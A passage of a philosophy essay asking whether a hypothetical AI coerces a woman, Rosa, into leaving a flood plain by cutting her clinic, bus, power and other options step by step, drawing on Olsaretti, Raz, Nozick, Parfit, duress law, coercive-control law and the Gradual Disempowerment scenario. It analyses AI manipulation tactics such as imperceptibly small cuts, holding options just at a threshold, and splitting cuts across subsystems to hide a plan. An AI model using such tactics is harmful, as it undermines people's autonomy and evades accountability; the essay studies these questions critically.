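Meeting the second part is not enough, because people often give valid consent when they have only one reasonable choice. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier discusses Wertheimer's example of a patient with gangrene who must agree to an amputation or probably die. She has no reasonable choice but to sign the consent form, yet nobody thinks this makes her consent invalid or that the surgeon has assaulted her. Wertheimer compared the millionaire's offer to the surgeon's and concluded that the mother's lack of options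 doesn't invalidate her consent either.

Gauthier objects that this overlooks what each woman would like best. The patient would most like to live and keep her leg, which medicine can't make possible. The mother would most like her child to have the operation without a deal with the millionaire, and a different health system could provide it. Rosa prefers her home as it used to be to the city, and the city to her home as it is now. Her first choice was available until the AI removed it, and the AI is also asking for her agreement.

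The AI can't justify its pressure by comparing the flood to gangrene and itself to a surgeon. A surgeon explains the disease and asks for consent to treat it, rather than making the patient's leg hurt more until she signs.

### Olsaretti on acceptable alternatives

The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti, in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004), gives an account of forced choices that doesn't require a threat. She distinguishes freedom, which depends on what a person is able to do, from voluntariness, which depends on why she does it. On her account, a choice is non-voluntary if the person makes it because she believes she has no acceptable alternative.

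*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases that Olsaretti uses to distinguish freedom from voluntariness. Daisy lives in a desert city and wants to leave, but she stays because she knows she would die on the way. Nobody stops her from leaving, so she is free to go, but she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence that she can't get through. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she loves the place and never thinks about the fence.

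Whether someone acts voluntarily also depends on what they believe about their options, as Colburn shows with two bank managers. Hilda opens the safe for a robber because she thinks his gun is loaded. It isn't, so she could safely have refused, but she still acts non-voluntarily. The same robber later points a loaded gun at Grace, who has heard Hilda's story and assumes the gun is empty. Grace opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, so she acts voluntarily, even though refusing would have killed her.

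So someone can take the only good option and still act voluntarily. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, gives the example of a worker who would starve without her job but would have chosen it even if she'd had acceptable alternatives. Suppose Rosa's neighbour Marta has wanted to live in the city for years, and the AI's cuts happen to finish just as she packs. Her other options are now as bad as Rosa's. She can complain that the AI took away her clinic, but the lack of anywhere else acceptable to live isn't why she moved.

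Rosa's case is less straightforward. An option is acceptable for her if it is worth 5 or more, so after step 7 only the city is acceptable. But the city was already her favourite at step 6, when the town was still worth 5. If the AI had asked her then, she would have agreed to move, and her choice would have been voluntary on Olsaretti's account because she still had an acceptable alternative. Step 7 removed that alternative without changing what she would choose.

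To decide whether step 7 turned a voluntary choice into a non-voluntary one, we could follow Bornschein's example and ask whether Rosa would still have chosen the city if she'd had an acceptable alternative. She would if we gave her back the town at 5, but not if we gave her back her home at 10, so the answer depends on which alternative we restore. It is probably better to look at her actual reasons. She may have moved because she couldn't go on living without a doctor and reliable power, or just because she thought the city slightly better than the town.

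If the AI had stopped at step 6, it would have got Rosa to move to the city, leaving her 4 points worse off, and Olsaretti would have to call the move voluntary. That seems a serious limitation if voluntary choice is supposed to protect people from such an AI, because the AI can take away nearly everything a person prefers as long as it leaves her one barely acceptable alternative.

The account handles irresistible offers better than Feinberg's. Colburn argues that we should judge each option on its own merits, and that an option is unacceptable only if it involves a loss that nobody could reasonably expect a person to bear. So a wonderful new option can't make the old ones unacceptable. If the AI raises the city's value to 16, Rosa's home is still worth 10, and she turns down an acceptable option when she leaves.

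Colburn also thinks that only losses to a person's own well-being should count. Otherwise a strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond would save it non-voluntarily, because morality leaves him no acceptable alternative. Olsaretti's reply, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, argues that the moral character of options should be allowed to affect whether a choice is voluntary. This could matter if an AI used someone's conscience to get her to relocate. Suppose it kept Rosa's own services running but stopped the home nurse who visits her elderly neighbour, so that Rosa felt obliged to take the old woman to the city. Rosa's own life at home would be as comfortable as before. Colburn would count the loss of the nurse only if Rosa treats her neighbour's well-being as part of her own, whereas Olsaretti leaves room for counting the obligation itself.

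### Raz's two cases

Joseph Raz asked more broadly what options a person needs over a lifetime to be autonomous, meaning at least partly the author of her own life. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options and independence. Raz illustrated the second condition with two invented cases in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

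In one example, a man has fallen into a pit and can't climb out or call for help. He has enough food to live there without suffering. He can decide whether to eat now or later, whether to sleep, and whether to scratch his left ear, but nothing he decides will make much difference to his life.

In the other case, a woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously, because a bad one could kill her. Avoiding the animal takes all her strength and intelligence, so she never gets a chance to think about anything else.

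Neither person has an adequate range of options, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all desperate. Giving the man more trivial choices would not help. Raz thought people need a variety of options, some with small consequences and some with lasting ones, and that they can't shape their lives if every decision is about staying alive.

Either of them could have ended up there without anyone else putting them there. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses the man in the pit to argue that if bad luck can stop someone from leading his life on his own terms, then autonomy needs more than freedom from interference by others. Wall also argues that whether a person or nature has blocked an option matters less than people usually think, at least for how valuable someone's set of options is. But he gives no formula for when a set is adequate.

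Frankfurt gave a similar pair of cases about responsibility. In the first, a man at a fork in the road goes right because somebody on the hillside has threatened to start an avalanche if he goes left. In the second, he goes right because he can see the snow is about to fall by itself. Frankfurt thought the man is equally free in both cases.

Suppose, similarly, that Rosa faces no AI, but a real flood wrecks the clinic, the bus route and the power lines, drives up insurance and rents, and ruins the lenders and employers nearby. Her options could end at exactly 4, 4, 3 and 6. If she moves to the city because nothing else is acceptable, Olsaretti would call her choice non-voluntary whether a flood or an AI was responsible. In *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, a critical review of Olsaretti's book, de Jasay complains that in her scheme people can be forced without anybody forcing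 them. That description is fair, but it isn't obviously a fault in the scheme, since people do say that a drought forced a family off its land. It does mean that showing Rosa moved non-voluntarily isn't enough to show that anyone wronged her.

Gordon Barnes raised a version of this worry with the example of a traveller lost in a desert. A stranger who knows the way offers to let the traveller follow him out. The traveller has no acceptable alternative, but the stranger does him no injustice. According to Bornschein, Olsaretti replied that a forced exchange may be unjust only when one party intentionally and avoidably contributes to the other being forced. On this view, if the stranger would help only in return for ten years of work at subsistence wages, he would be contributing, because he set the terms. Bornschein doubts that he would be contributing even then, since he didn't get the traveller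 lost.

Whatever we think about the stranger, the AI can't use Bornschein's defence, because it made every cut itself. Raz's second condition, an adequate range of options, gives Rosa a weaker complaint. The city may offer her plenty of different things to do with her life, perhaps more than the flood plain did, so she may still have an adequate range. The AI could therefore have violated Raz's third condition, independence, without violating his second.

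Bornschein also points out that if a lack of acceptable alternatives were enough to cancel an agreement, nobody could enforce a contract that a very poor person had signed out of need. Lenders and employers would then be reluctant to deal with the poor at all. Courts avoid this result by requiring more than a lack of alternatives.

### What courts require

Criminal law sets strict conditions for defendants who say that someone forced them to commit a crime. Wright, a law professor, quotes the test that some US federal courts use. The defendant must have faced an immediate threat that gave him a well-grounded fear of death or serious injury, with no reasonable opportunity to avoid the danger. In one case, a gang leader allegedly told a man who owed him drug money that the gang would kill several of the man's close relatives unless he robbed banks. The court indicated that the man had a defence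 only if he had no alternative to committing the crime.

Wright thinks that refining such tests will never make them clear. He asks why the threat has to be immediate if it is certain to be carried out eventually, and why a near-certain moderate injury can't count for more than an even chance of a slightly worse one. In sentencing, courts have accepted threats of damage to property as a reason for a lower sentence, but not threats of financial hardship, however severe. He concludes that the law should stop using the idea of coercion. This defence would not help Rosa if, for example, she forged a medical certificate to get her power back.

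Contract law requires less than Frankfurt does to establish duress. The American Law Institute's 1981 *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a summary of US contract law that judges often follow, though it isn't a statute. Section 175 lets a person cancel a contract for duress if the other side's improper threat induced her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative. The official commentary rejects, as too vague to be practical, the older requirement that the threat overcome the victim's free will or be one that would frighten a person of ordinary firmness. American contract law has therefore moved away from tests like Frankfurt's.

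Section 176 says which threats are improper. They fall into two groups. A threat in the first group is improper whatever the terms of the deal:

- a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), or one that would itself be a crime or a tort if it got the threatener property;
- a threat of criminal prosecution;
- a threat, made in bad faith, to bring a civil case;
- a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract with the victim.

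A threat in the second group is improper only if the resulting deal is also on unfair terms:

- the threatened act would harm the victim without significantly benefiting the person who threatens it;
- earlier unfair dealing by that person has made the threat significantly more effective;
- the threat is in some other way a use of power for illegitimate ends.

Suppose, as before, that Rosa's agreement to move also transfers her house to the AI. Her first difficulty is that the AI never threatened her in words. But under the commentary, a threat can be implied by conduct, including past conduct. If someone hits a man and then holds out a contract, the man may reasonably expect another blow if he doesn't sign. Rosa could argue that seven cuts in a row implied an eighth. She must also have agreed in order to avoid further cuts, as Nozick's account requires too.

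She would then have to show that the threat was improper. Closing a clinic is not usually a crime or a tort, so she would probably have to rely on the second group. A landlord who raises the rent gains money, but the AI gains nothing from closing the clinic except Rosa's departure, so it comes close to threatening harm without benefiting from it. Its earlier cuts might also count as unfair dealing that made the implied threat more effective. But the second group applies only if the terms are unfair. If the AI pays a full and fair price for the house, Rosa probably can't cancel the contract, however few alternatives she had.

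Rosa must also have had no reasonable alternative, and according to the commentary, a legal remedy can count as one. If she could have gone to court in time to keep the clinic open, a judge may tell her that she should have.

English courts have had to decide more directly whether lawful acts can amount to duress. In *Pakistan International Airlines v Times Travel* (2021), the claimant was a small travel agency in Birmingham that made nearly all its money from selling the airline's tickets. The airline was then the only one flying direct between the UK and Pakistan. In 2012, during a dispute over commission that its agents said it owed them, the airline gave notice that it was ending their contracts, and it cut Times Travel's allocation from 300 tickets a fortnight to 60. It was legally entitled to do both. It offered the agency a new contract if the agency gave up its claims to past commission.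 Times Travel signed because it would otherwise have gone out of business. It later sued for the commission.

The trial judge found duress, but the Court of Appeal disagreed, and in 2021 all five Supreme Court justices held that the agency could not cancel the waiver. They accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, but said this will be rare in business because English law has no general rule against using a strong bargaining position. The threat must be illegitimate, it must have caused the other side to agree, and the other side must have had no reasonable alternative. The majority held that such a threat is illegitimate only if the conduct is highly reprehensible, and the airline's hard bargaining was not. Lord Burrows, in a separate judgment, would have found duress if the airline had both made the agency more vulnerable and demanded the waiver in bad faith, but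 the airline honestly believed that it didn't owe the commission.

The majority recognised one pattern that resembles Rosa's case, in which someone uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre another party into a weak position and then gets a waiver from them. Their example was *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), where the former chairman of a failed company obstructed its liquidators, using methods including forgery and false evidence, until they agreed to drop their claims against him. The AI also manoeuvred Rosa into a weak position, but it did this by closing and rationing services it had the authority to run, which is closer to cutting the ticket allocation than to forgery. Her better argument might be that a public body shouldn't use its powers over clinics and buses for this purpose, though that would be a complaint about the misuse of public power and not about her contract.

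### How much of the budget is too much

Congress can attach conditions to the money it gives to the states, but the US Supreme Court has said since the 1930s that at some point pressure turns into compulsion. Two of the Court's cases come unusually close to putting a number on that point, though they are about states rather than people.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that withheld 5 per cent of certain federal highway funds from states with a minimum drinking age below 21. The Court described the condition as relatively mild encouragement. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, risked losing less than half of one per cent of its budget.

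*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that the states and the federal government fund jointly. Congress wanted the states to cover many more adults, and a state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including what it already received for existing patients. That money made up more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. Seven of the nine justices found this unconstitutionally coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head". The Court let states refuse the expansion and keep the money they already had.

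| | *Dole* | *NFIB* |
|---|---|---|
| What Congress wanted | Drinking age of 21 | Medicaid for more adults |
| What a refusing state could lose | 5% of certain highway funds | All federal Medicaid funds |
| Share of the state's budget | Under 0.5% | Over 10% |
| Result | Upheld | Coercive |

Roberts declined to say where between the two figures compulsion begins, but he said the Medicaid condition was past that point. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered the states a larger programme, leaving them with the same choice. Her objection also raises a problem for theories that tie coercion to rights, because the states had no permanent right to the money, yet seven justices thought that threatening to withdraw it could coerce them.

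A single step takes 2 of the original 10 points from Rosa's home, and by step 4 it has lost 6. Both losses are far more than 10 per cent, but a share of her points isn't comparable to a share of a state's budget. A state that loses a tenth of its revenue has to close hospitals or raise taxes, whereas Rosa might give up a tenth of her home's value and hardly notice. Even so, the size of a loss can matter when the party imposing it is free to act, as it did in the Medicaid case. Roberts also objected there that Congress was using money for an existing programme to get states to accept what was really a new one. The AI similarly used Rosa's clinic and power supply to settle the separate question of where she should live.

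### Who sets the threshold

Everything said about acceptable options in Rosa's case has assumed a threshold of 5. Moving it by a single point can reverse the verdict.

| Threshold | Acceptable alternatives to the city after step 7 | When the last one disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Home, village, town | Never |
| 4 | Home, village | Never |
| 5 | None | Step 7 |
| 6 | None | Step 6 |
| 7 | None, and the city isn't acceptable either | Step 6 |

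If the threshold for acceptability is 4, Rosa moves voluntarily because staying at home would have been acceptable. If it is 6, she has no acceptable alternative left by the time the city becomes her favourite option. If it is 7, all four options are unacceptable and she would be choosing the least bad one.

On Olsaretti's view, Rosa can't set the threshold herself, even though she has to live with the result. Colburn illustrates why with a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink. If his opinion settled the matter, he would drink champagne at parties non-voluntarily and couldn't be responsible for it. The same rule would let Rosa get out of almost any agreement by saying afterwards that she had found everything else unacceptable.

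Olsaretti's standard is objective well-being. She hasn't fully defined it, but according to Bornschein, her example of an unacceptable alternative is one that would leave a person without basic needs such as food, water or shelter. By that example alone, Rosa's house might still be acceptable after step 7, because it has a roof and some power, and she can get to a shop. But a doctor may well be a basic need too, and then whether the house is acceptable depends a lot on how far away the next clinic is.

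An objective standard also lets the AI argue that it took away no acceptable option. By its own figures, Rosa's other three options were worth only 2 each from the start, so she never had an acceptable alternative to the city.

Colburn's example of the bank managers suggests one reply. Olsaretti's standard of acceptability is objective, but whether Rosa acted voluntarily depends on what she believed about her options and why she chose as she did. She lived on the flood plain because she liked it, and she would have left because the AI made it unbearable. The AI's low opinion of the house explains neither decision. If the AI thinks she underestimates the floods, then in its view she is in the same position as Grace, who needs to be told that the gun is loaded, and it can tell Rosa how dangerous the floods are.

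The reply protects Rosa's reasons, but somebody still has to decide how much loss she should have to bear. The AI shouldn't decide, because it has a stake in the answer, and so does Rosa. Courts can decide, and regularly do in contract cases, but usually only after the event. By then Rosa may have sold the house and the clinic may have been empty for years.

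## Many small steps

Suppose Rosa had complained on the day her flood insurance went up. The AI could have replied that prices change, that her sister's village was still worth 8 to her, and that a more expensive policy doesn't force anyone out of a house. It could have said something similar about each of the other cuts. Each reply might have sounded fair at the time, but she would still have ended up with only one acceptable option.

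### Nozick's question about closed options

Nozick came close to this problem briefly in his 1969 essay. The Stanford entry, *Coercion*, lists the questions he raised there. Suppose P coerces Q into doing A, and there are only two ways to do A. Has P also coerced Q into the one that Q picks? If the AI had threatened Rosa into leaving home and she had picked the village over the town, most people would say that it coerced her into leaving but not into living near her sister. If it had ruined the village and the town beforehand, leaving home would have meant moving to the city, and it would sound like a quibble to say that the AI coerced her into leaving but not into moving there.

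Nozick also asked about actions that depend on other actions. Suppose Rosa needs the bus to visit her sister, and the AI threatens her out of taking it. Has the AI also coerced her out of the visit, and does it matter whether she was planning one? More generally, if P's earlier coercion has made an action impossible for Q, has P coerced Q into not doing it, even though Q perhaps no longer thinks about it? Nozick did not answer this question.

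His own conditions suggest that the answer is no. Q has to hold back from the action partly to make P's threatened consequence less likely, and someone who never thinks about an action isn't holding back from it for any reason. But then the AI would be coercing Rosa while she still longed for the village and would stop coercing her once she gave up hope. The older view, which ties coercion to force, gives a more natural answer, since a prisoner who hasn't thought about escape for twenty years is still locked in.

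The two answers differ because they focus on different people. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, Scott Anderson calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how a demand or threat changes the situation of the person who receives it. Nozick's account is coercee-focused, and it offers little basis for identifying coercion once the person has stopped noticing.

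Rosa's case is harder than the one Nozick described, because he asked about earlier acts of *coercion* and none of the AI's cuts meets his conditions. He discussed a closer match only briefly, a case of deterrence in which P arranges matters so that bad consequences will obviously follow if Q does something, but never tells Q not to do it. According to the *Coercion* handout on Nozick, if P made the arrangement openly and for that purpose, Q can reasonably say "He forced me not to". That would give Rosa a complaint about a single large arrangement, but it doesn't settle whether seven small ones add up to a large one.

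### What each step changes

The next table follows Rosa's options through the seven steps, with 5 again as the threshold for an acceptable option.

| Step | Value of best option | Loss since the previous step | Loss since the start | Acceptable options | Options formally open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | | | 4 | 4 |
| 1. Clinic | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Insurance | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
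| 3. Bus | 7 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Power | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5. Farm loans | 7 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6. Rents | 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7. Job office | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Steps 2, 4, 5 and 7 leave her best option as good as it was the day before. If we judge each step only by whether it makes her best option worse than it was the day before, we miss more than half of the sequence. These omissions matter because steps 4, 5 and 7 are the ones that take away an acceptable option.

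Step 2 doesn't lower the value of her best option, because the village is already worth as much to her as her home, and it doesn't make her home unacceptable. But the next step makes her worse off only because of step 2. If the AI had left her insurance alone, ending the bus wouldn't have made her worse off, since she would still have had a home worth 8.

Comparing a situation with the one just before it is reasonable. In a street robbery, nobody has to ask how far back the baseline should go. Resetting the baseline doesn't change the total either, since the separate losses of 2, 1 and 1 still add up to 4. The problem arises when we also say that a small loss is too trivial to coerce anyone, as most accounts sensibly do. Suppose a loss has to reach 3 points to count. None of the seven steps causes a loss that large, but the total loss since the start meets the threshold at step 3.

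Anyone who prefers the fixed baseline has to say what date it is fixed at. Rosa's region presumably had more buses thirty years ago, and the AI didn't take those away.

### Counting options

The last column of the table never changes. A well-known result in economics implies that, under certain assumptions, this column is the right measure of Rosa's freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a way to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice they give. They were interested in freedom for its own sake, apart from whatever good things it helps people get. They proposed three conditions, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets out along these lines:

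- Any two sets that contain a single option each give the same amount of freedom.
- A set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- If we add the same new option to two sets, or remove the same option from both, their ranking doesn't change.

Counting the options is the only ranking that satisfies all three conditions, though each condition sounds harmless. Suppose one set contains Rosa's home and the village, and another contains the town and the city. Home alone gives the same freedom as the town alone, so when the village is added to both, home and village give the same freedom as town and village. The village alone also gives the same freedom as the city alone, so when the town is added to both, town and village give the same freedom as town and city. Home and village therefore give exactly as much freedom as town and city, however good or bad any of them is. The same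 reasoning works for larger sets, and the condition about two options ensures that a bigger set always gives more freedom.

Rosa has four options at the start and four at the end, so by this measure the AI has not reduced her freedom. She might object that a home with a clinic nearby and a home without one are different options. But then step 1 replaces one option with another, and under the first condition the two count equally. She could instead say that she used to have two ways of living at home, with and without going to the clinic, and that the AI has removed the first. The count would then go down, but it would go down by the same amount if the AI removed a vending machine from the bus station.

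Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe counting as a naive principle. Foster weakened their conditions to see which one led to it. With weaker versions of the second and third, the only rankings left either count options, count them up to some limit, or treat every set as equal. All of these would still give Rosa the same score before and after the cuts. Foster concluded that the key condition is the one that treats all sets with a single option as equal.

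A rival approach in economics values a set of options by the best one in it. The second column of the table uses this measure, which reflects Rosa's loss but gives no weight to anything she doesn't choose. Foster illustrates the problem using the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. If we look only at her best option, she is no better off with a wide range of careers open to her than if civil engineering were the only one.

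Options that a person doesn't choose could still matter because she may change her mind. Suppose that after step 4, Rosa knows her sister may fall ill, which would make the village worth 3 more points to Rosa. With her sister ill, the village would be worth 9 before the AI stops the farm loans and 7 afterwards, the same as the town. So Rosa loses 2 points from step 5 if her sister falls ill and nothing if her sister stays well. Foster describes a ranking, *effective freedom*, that takes this into account. One set of options ranks at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good under every set of preferences the person might turn out to have.

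Counting the acceptable options is a rougher way of doing something similar. The count includes the village even while Rosa prefers the town, as long as the village is good enough to live in, so the count falls at step 5.

### No single step makes the difference

An AI defending itself could adapt the ancient Greek puzzle of the heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so no amount of sand is a heap.

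Closing a clinic is too big a change to compare with a grain of sand, but the AI could work in smaller steps. Suppose it gets Rosa to the same position with 140 cuts, each worth a tenth of a point. The clinic shuts a few minutes earlier each month, and rents in the town go up by a coin or two. Rosa never notices any change from one day to the next. Making no cuts isn't coercion. If some number of cuts isn't coercion, adding one that she can't notice won't make it coercion. So neither 140 cuts nor 1,400 would be coercion.

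The same reasoning works backwards. Suppose the cuts have gone on until Rosa would starve anywhere but the city, and we agree that the AI has coerced her. If taking back a tenth of a point can't turn coercion into something else, she would still be coerced with one cut fewer, with two fewer, and eventually with none. The AI would then have coerced her before it did anything. Both arguments rest on the same assumption about tiny changes, and their conclusions contradict each other, so the assumption must be faulty. Philosophers disagree about why. Some think there is a sharp boundary that nobody can locate, while others think some middle cases are neither clearly coercion nor clearly something else. Neither view implies that the two ends of the sequence are alike.

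The argument does show that any exact threshold will be partly arbitrary. With cuts of a tenth of a point, the town stops being acceptable when it falls from 5 to 4.9, and nobody could explain why that tenth matters more than the others. Legal limits such as speed limits and drinking ages are also partly arbitrary, and they work well enough when most people aren't trying to get as close to them as possible. But an AI that knew the threshold could hold the town at exactly 5.

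The claim that no single step makes the difference can also be about causes, and then whether it is true depends on what we measure. If we undo just one of the seven original steps after all of them have been taken, Rosa's home or the village goes back up to 6, or the town goes back up to 5. None of these beats the city, so her best option is still worth 6. The AI could truthfully say of each cut that, given the other six, it made no difference to how well she could do, although the seven together lowered the value of her best option by 4 points. But undoing any one cut would also give her back an acceptable alternative. So if we count acceptable options, every cut was necessary to leave her with only the city.

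The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge acts one at a time in cases like this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to feel, but who together cause agony. Parfit argued that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. His argument is about wrongness, not coercion, but it removes one reason to think that seven cuts that each look permissible must add up to a permissible result.

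### Coercive control

The criminal law on domestic abuse has faced a practical version of this problem. The American sociologist Evan Stark argued in *Coercive Control* (2007) that police and courts were judging abuse one assault at a time, which made most incidents look too minor to take seriously. He described abuse as a continuing course of conduct in which a man isolates his partner, takes charge of her money and makes rules about how she dresses, cooks or uses the phone. The man enforces these rules with intimidation and often with frequent low-level violence. Stark thought the main harm was to the woman's liberty, which a list of her injuries would not show.

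Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it a crime in England and Wales to behave repeatedly or continuously in a controlling or coercive way towards a partner, former partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will. An effect is serious if the victim fears violence on at least two occasions, or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. *Controlling Coercive Behaviour* (2021) traces the offence to March 2013, when the government changed its definition of domestic violence to include patterns of incidents.

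Under section 76, the prosecution has to prove that the behaviour as a whole had a serious effect, but not that any one incident did. The section can't apply to the AI, which isn't a member of Rosa's family. But suppose she had a husband who was afraid of floods and, over a year, sold her car, cancelled her appointments at the clinic, let the insurance lapse and talked her sister out of having her to stay. Any one of these might look like an ordinary quarrel, but a court could consider them together.

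Her husband could argue that he believed he was acting in her best interests, but his behaviour must also have been reasonable in all the circumstances. A husband who sincerely wanted to save his wife from drowning might still be convicted, since it is hard to see why saving her required cancelling her medical appointments. He needs only enough evidence to raise the defence, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence isn't available for behaviour that made her fear violence.

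The statute deals with adding up incidents better than it deals with gradual change. If the victim doesn't fear violence, the offence requires serious alarm or distress. A husband who did all this in a month would probably cause it. If he took ten years, Rosa might adjust to each loss before the next one came, and she might never be distressed enough for the offence to apply. An AI making 140 unnoticeable cuts would stay within the law even more easily.

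### Steps that belong to one plan

Adding up steps risks counting too much as coercion. Over twenty years, a family in the countryside may lose the bank branch, the primary school and the evening bus, while the tax on petrol keeps rising. By the time they move to a city, they may have lost more than Rosa did. If any series of losses can add up to coercion, then the bank, the council and the finance ministry together coerced this family, although none of them cared where the family lived. Governments would find it hard to avoid coercing people in this way almost every year.

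The natural reply is that we should add up steps only if they belong to one plan. The same agent, or several agents working together, must take each step partly because it helps make the favoured option the only good one left. The bank closed its branch to save money and the council closed the school because it had too few pupils, so their decisions stay separate. The AI made all seven cuts to move Rosa, so we can treat them as one act.

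*Controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship*, a safeguarding text about section 76, similarly describes the behaviour as a "purposeful pattern" that takes place over time. The statute is broader. It requires repeated behaviour by one person with effects he should have foreseen, but not a plan. A thoughtless bully who controls his wife out of habit could be guilty under section 76, whereas the one-plan criterion would treat each of his acts separately.

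The plan can matter even when it doesn't affect how many options a person ends up with. In another version of Foster's example, Jill becomes a teacher after her society has closed most occupations to her, including engineering, because it considers them unsuitable for women. Foster says we shouldn't ignore this even if she would have become a teacher anyway. He distinguishes a person's opportunities from the process by which she comes to choose among them, and a plan to steer her is part of that process.

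The criterion also helps decide where to start measuring, because the baseline can be the situation when the plan began. Suppose the AI made the first four cuts to balance its budget and only afterwards decided it wanted Rosa in the city. Its plan then covers steps 5 to 7, which lower her best option from 7 to 6 and her acceptable options from three to one. The AI is therefore less to blame than if it had planned all seven steps, even though Rosa ends up in the same position.

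We can look for an AI's plan even if it doesn't admit to having one. One test is whether it would have closed the town's job office if Rosa had already left after step 6. If it would have kept the office open, then it closed the office because of her. The closure suggests a plan in any case, because the city was already her favourite and the closure only took away her last acceptable alternative.

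The one-plan criterion doesn't exempt all ordinary policy. A city council might spend ten years raising parking charges, narrowing roads and charging drivers to enter the centre to get people out of their cars. That is one plan, but this only allows us to add the steps together. We still have to ask whether the total leaves drivers below the right baseline and without an acceptable alternative. Most may have a decent bus to catch, in which case the total isn't coercive for them either. A disabled driver who can't use the bus may have no acceptable way of getting to work, and her complaint deserves a proper answer.

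An AI could not escape the criterion by delegating, either. It might put separate systems in charge of the clinic, the insurance and the buses, each with an innocent goal such as reducing waste. The plan would still be the AI's if it chose those goals because it predicted that together they would drive Rosa out.

### Narrowing without a planner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose options and influence without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the US economy by one measure, and consumer spending about 70 per cent by another. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do most of the work, including governing, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to give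 them what they want.

Competition helps drive this process. A company that insists on close human oversight of its AI systems may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. As more social and cultural life passes through AI systems, people who refuse to use them also give up more. Kulveit and colleagues think that some parts of culture may eventually offer no workable way to opt out, which they compare to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

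Policies meant to help can also make people more dependent. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people may be comfortable, but they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. In the milder form of the scenario, people get richer while losing their say over how the economy develops. A metric based on the value of a person's best option could keep rising while all this happens.

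Kulveit and colleagues stress that none of this requires a deliberate scheme or a grab for power by AI systems. It could happen even if every system did exactly what its instructions required. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. The forecast is open to dispute. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But the one-plan criterion has to give a sensible answer about such a world even if that world is unlikely to exist.

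We can put Rosa in a small version of this, where the cuts are made by seven separate systems, each run by a different organisation, instead of one AI. One system closes a health clinic with few patients, another raises the price of insurance to match the flood risk, and a third drops a bus route that loses money. A fourth rations power from the grid, and a fifth stops a bank's lending to farms. A sixth raises a letting agency's rents in the town because people are arriving from the flood plain, and the seventh moves the employment service's job office online. Rosa ends up with options worth 4, 4, 3 and 6, and she moves to the city.

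By the one-plan criterion, nobody coerced her. That seems right, since none of the seven systems was trying to make her leave, and none would have acted differently if she had stayed. But she has lost as much as she did before, and now there is no single party she could ask to stop. A rule against coercion would not have protected her, even if it added up all the steps in a plan. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and protecting human influence over whole institutions instead, though they say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

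Some of the parties in such a world may foresee the outcome. The letting agency may know that the clinic has closed and count on it when setting the rents. Like the landlord who charged Rosa double, it is taking advantage of decisions it didn't make, so under the criterion it is answerable only for the rents. It would fare no worse under section 76, if that were extended to companies, because the statute too concerns what one party does repeatedly, and the agency has raised the rents once.

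The hardest case for the criterion is a benevolent AI that takes over the region after all seven cuts and could easily reopen the clinic. If it leaves the clinic closed because another district needs the doctors more, it has no plan for Rosa. But if it has enough doctors and money, and keeps the clinic closed because it has worked out that Rosa will then move somewhere safer, its refusal to reopen the clinic is the first step of a plan. It has made nothing worse, but it is using the closure to get her to move, just as the original AI did.

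## Whether good aims change the verdict

An AI that makes Rosa's home worse to get her away from a flood can defend itself by pointing to its aim. It might argue that pressure for a person's own good isn't coercion, or that it is coercion but justified. The best-interests defence to a charge of controlling behaviour is of the second kind, since a husband needs it only if his behaviour was controlling or coercive to begin with. The first defence depends on what coercion is, while the second depends on how much good the pressure does, whether something milder would have worked, and whether the AI had the right to decide.

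### Hayek on serving another's purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek's definition of coercion in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) seems to support the first defence. He wrote that coercion makes one man's actions serve another man's will, "not for his own but for the other's purpose". The AI could argue that Rosa serves her own purpose by moving to the city, because she wants to stay alive.

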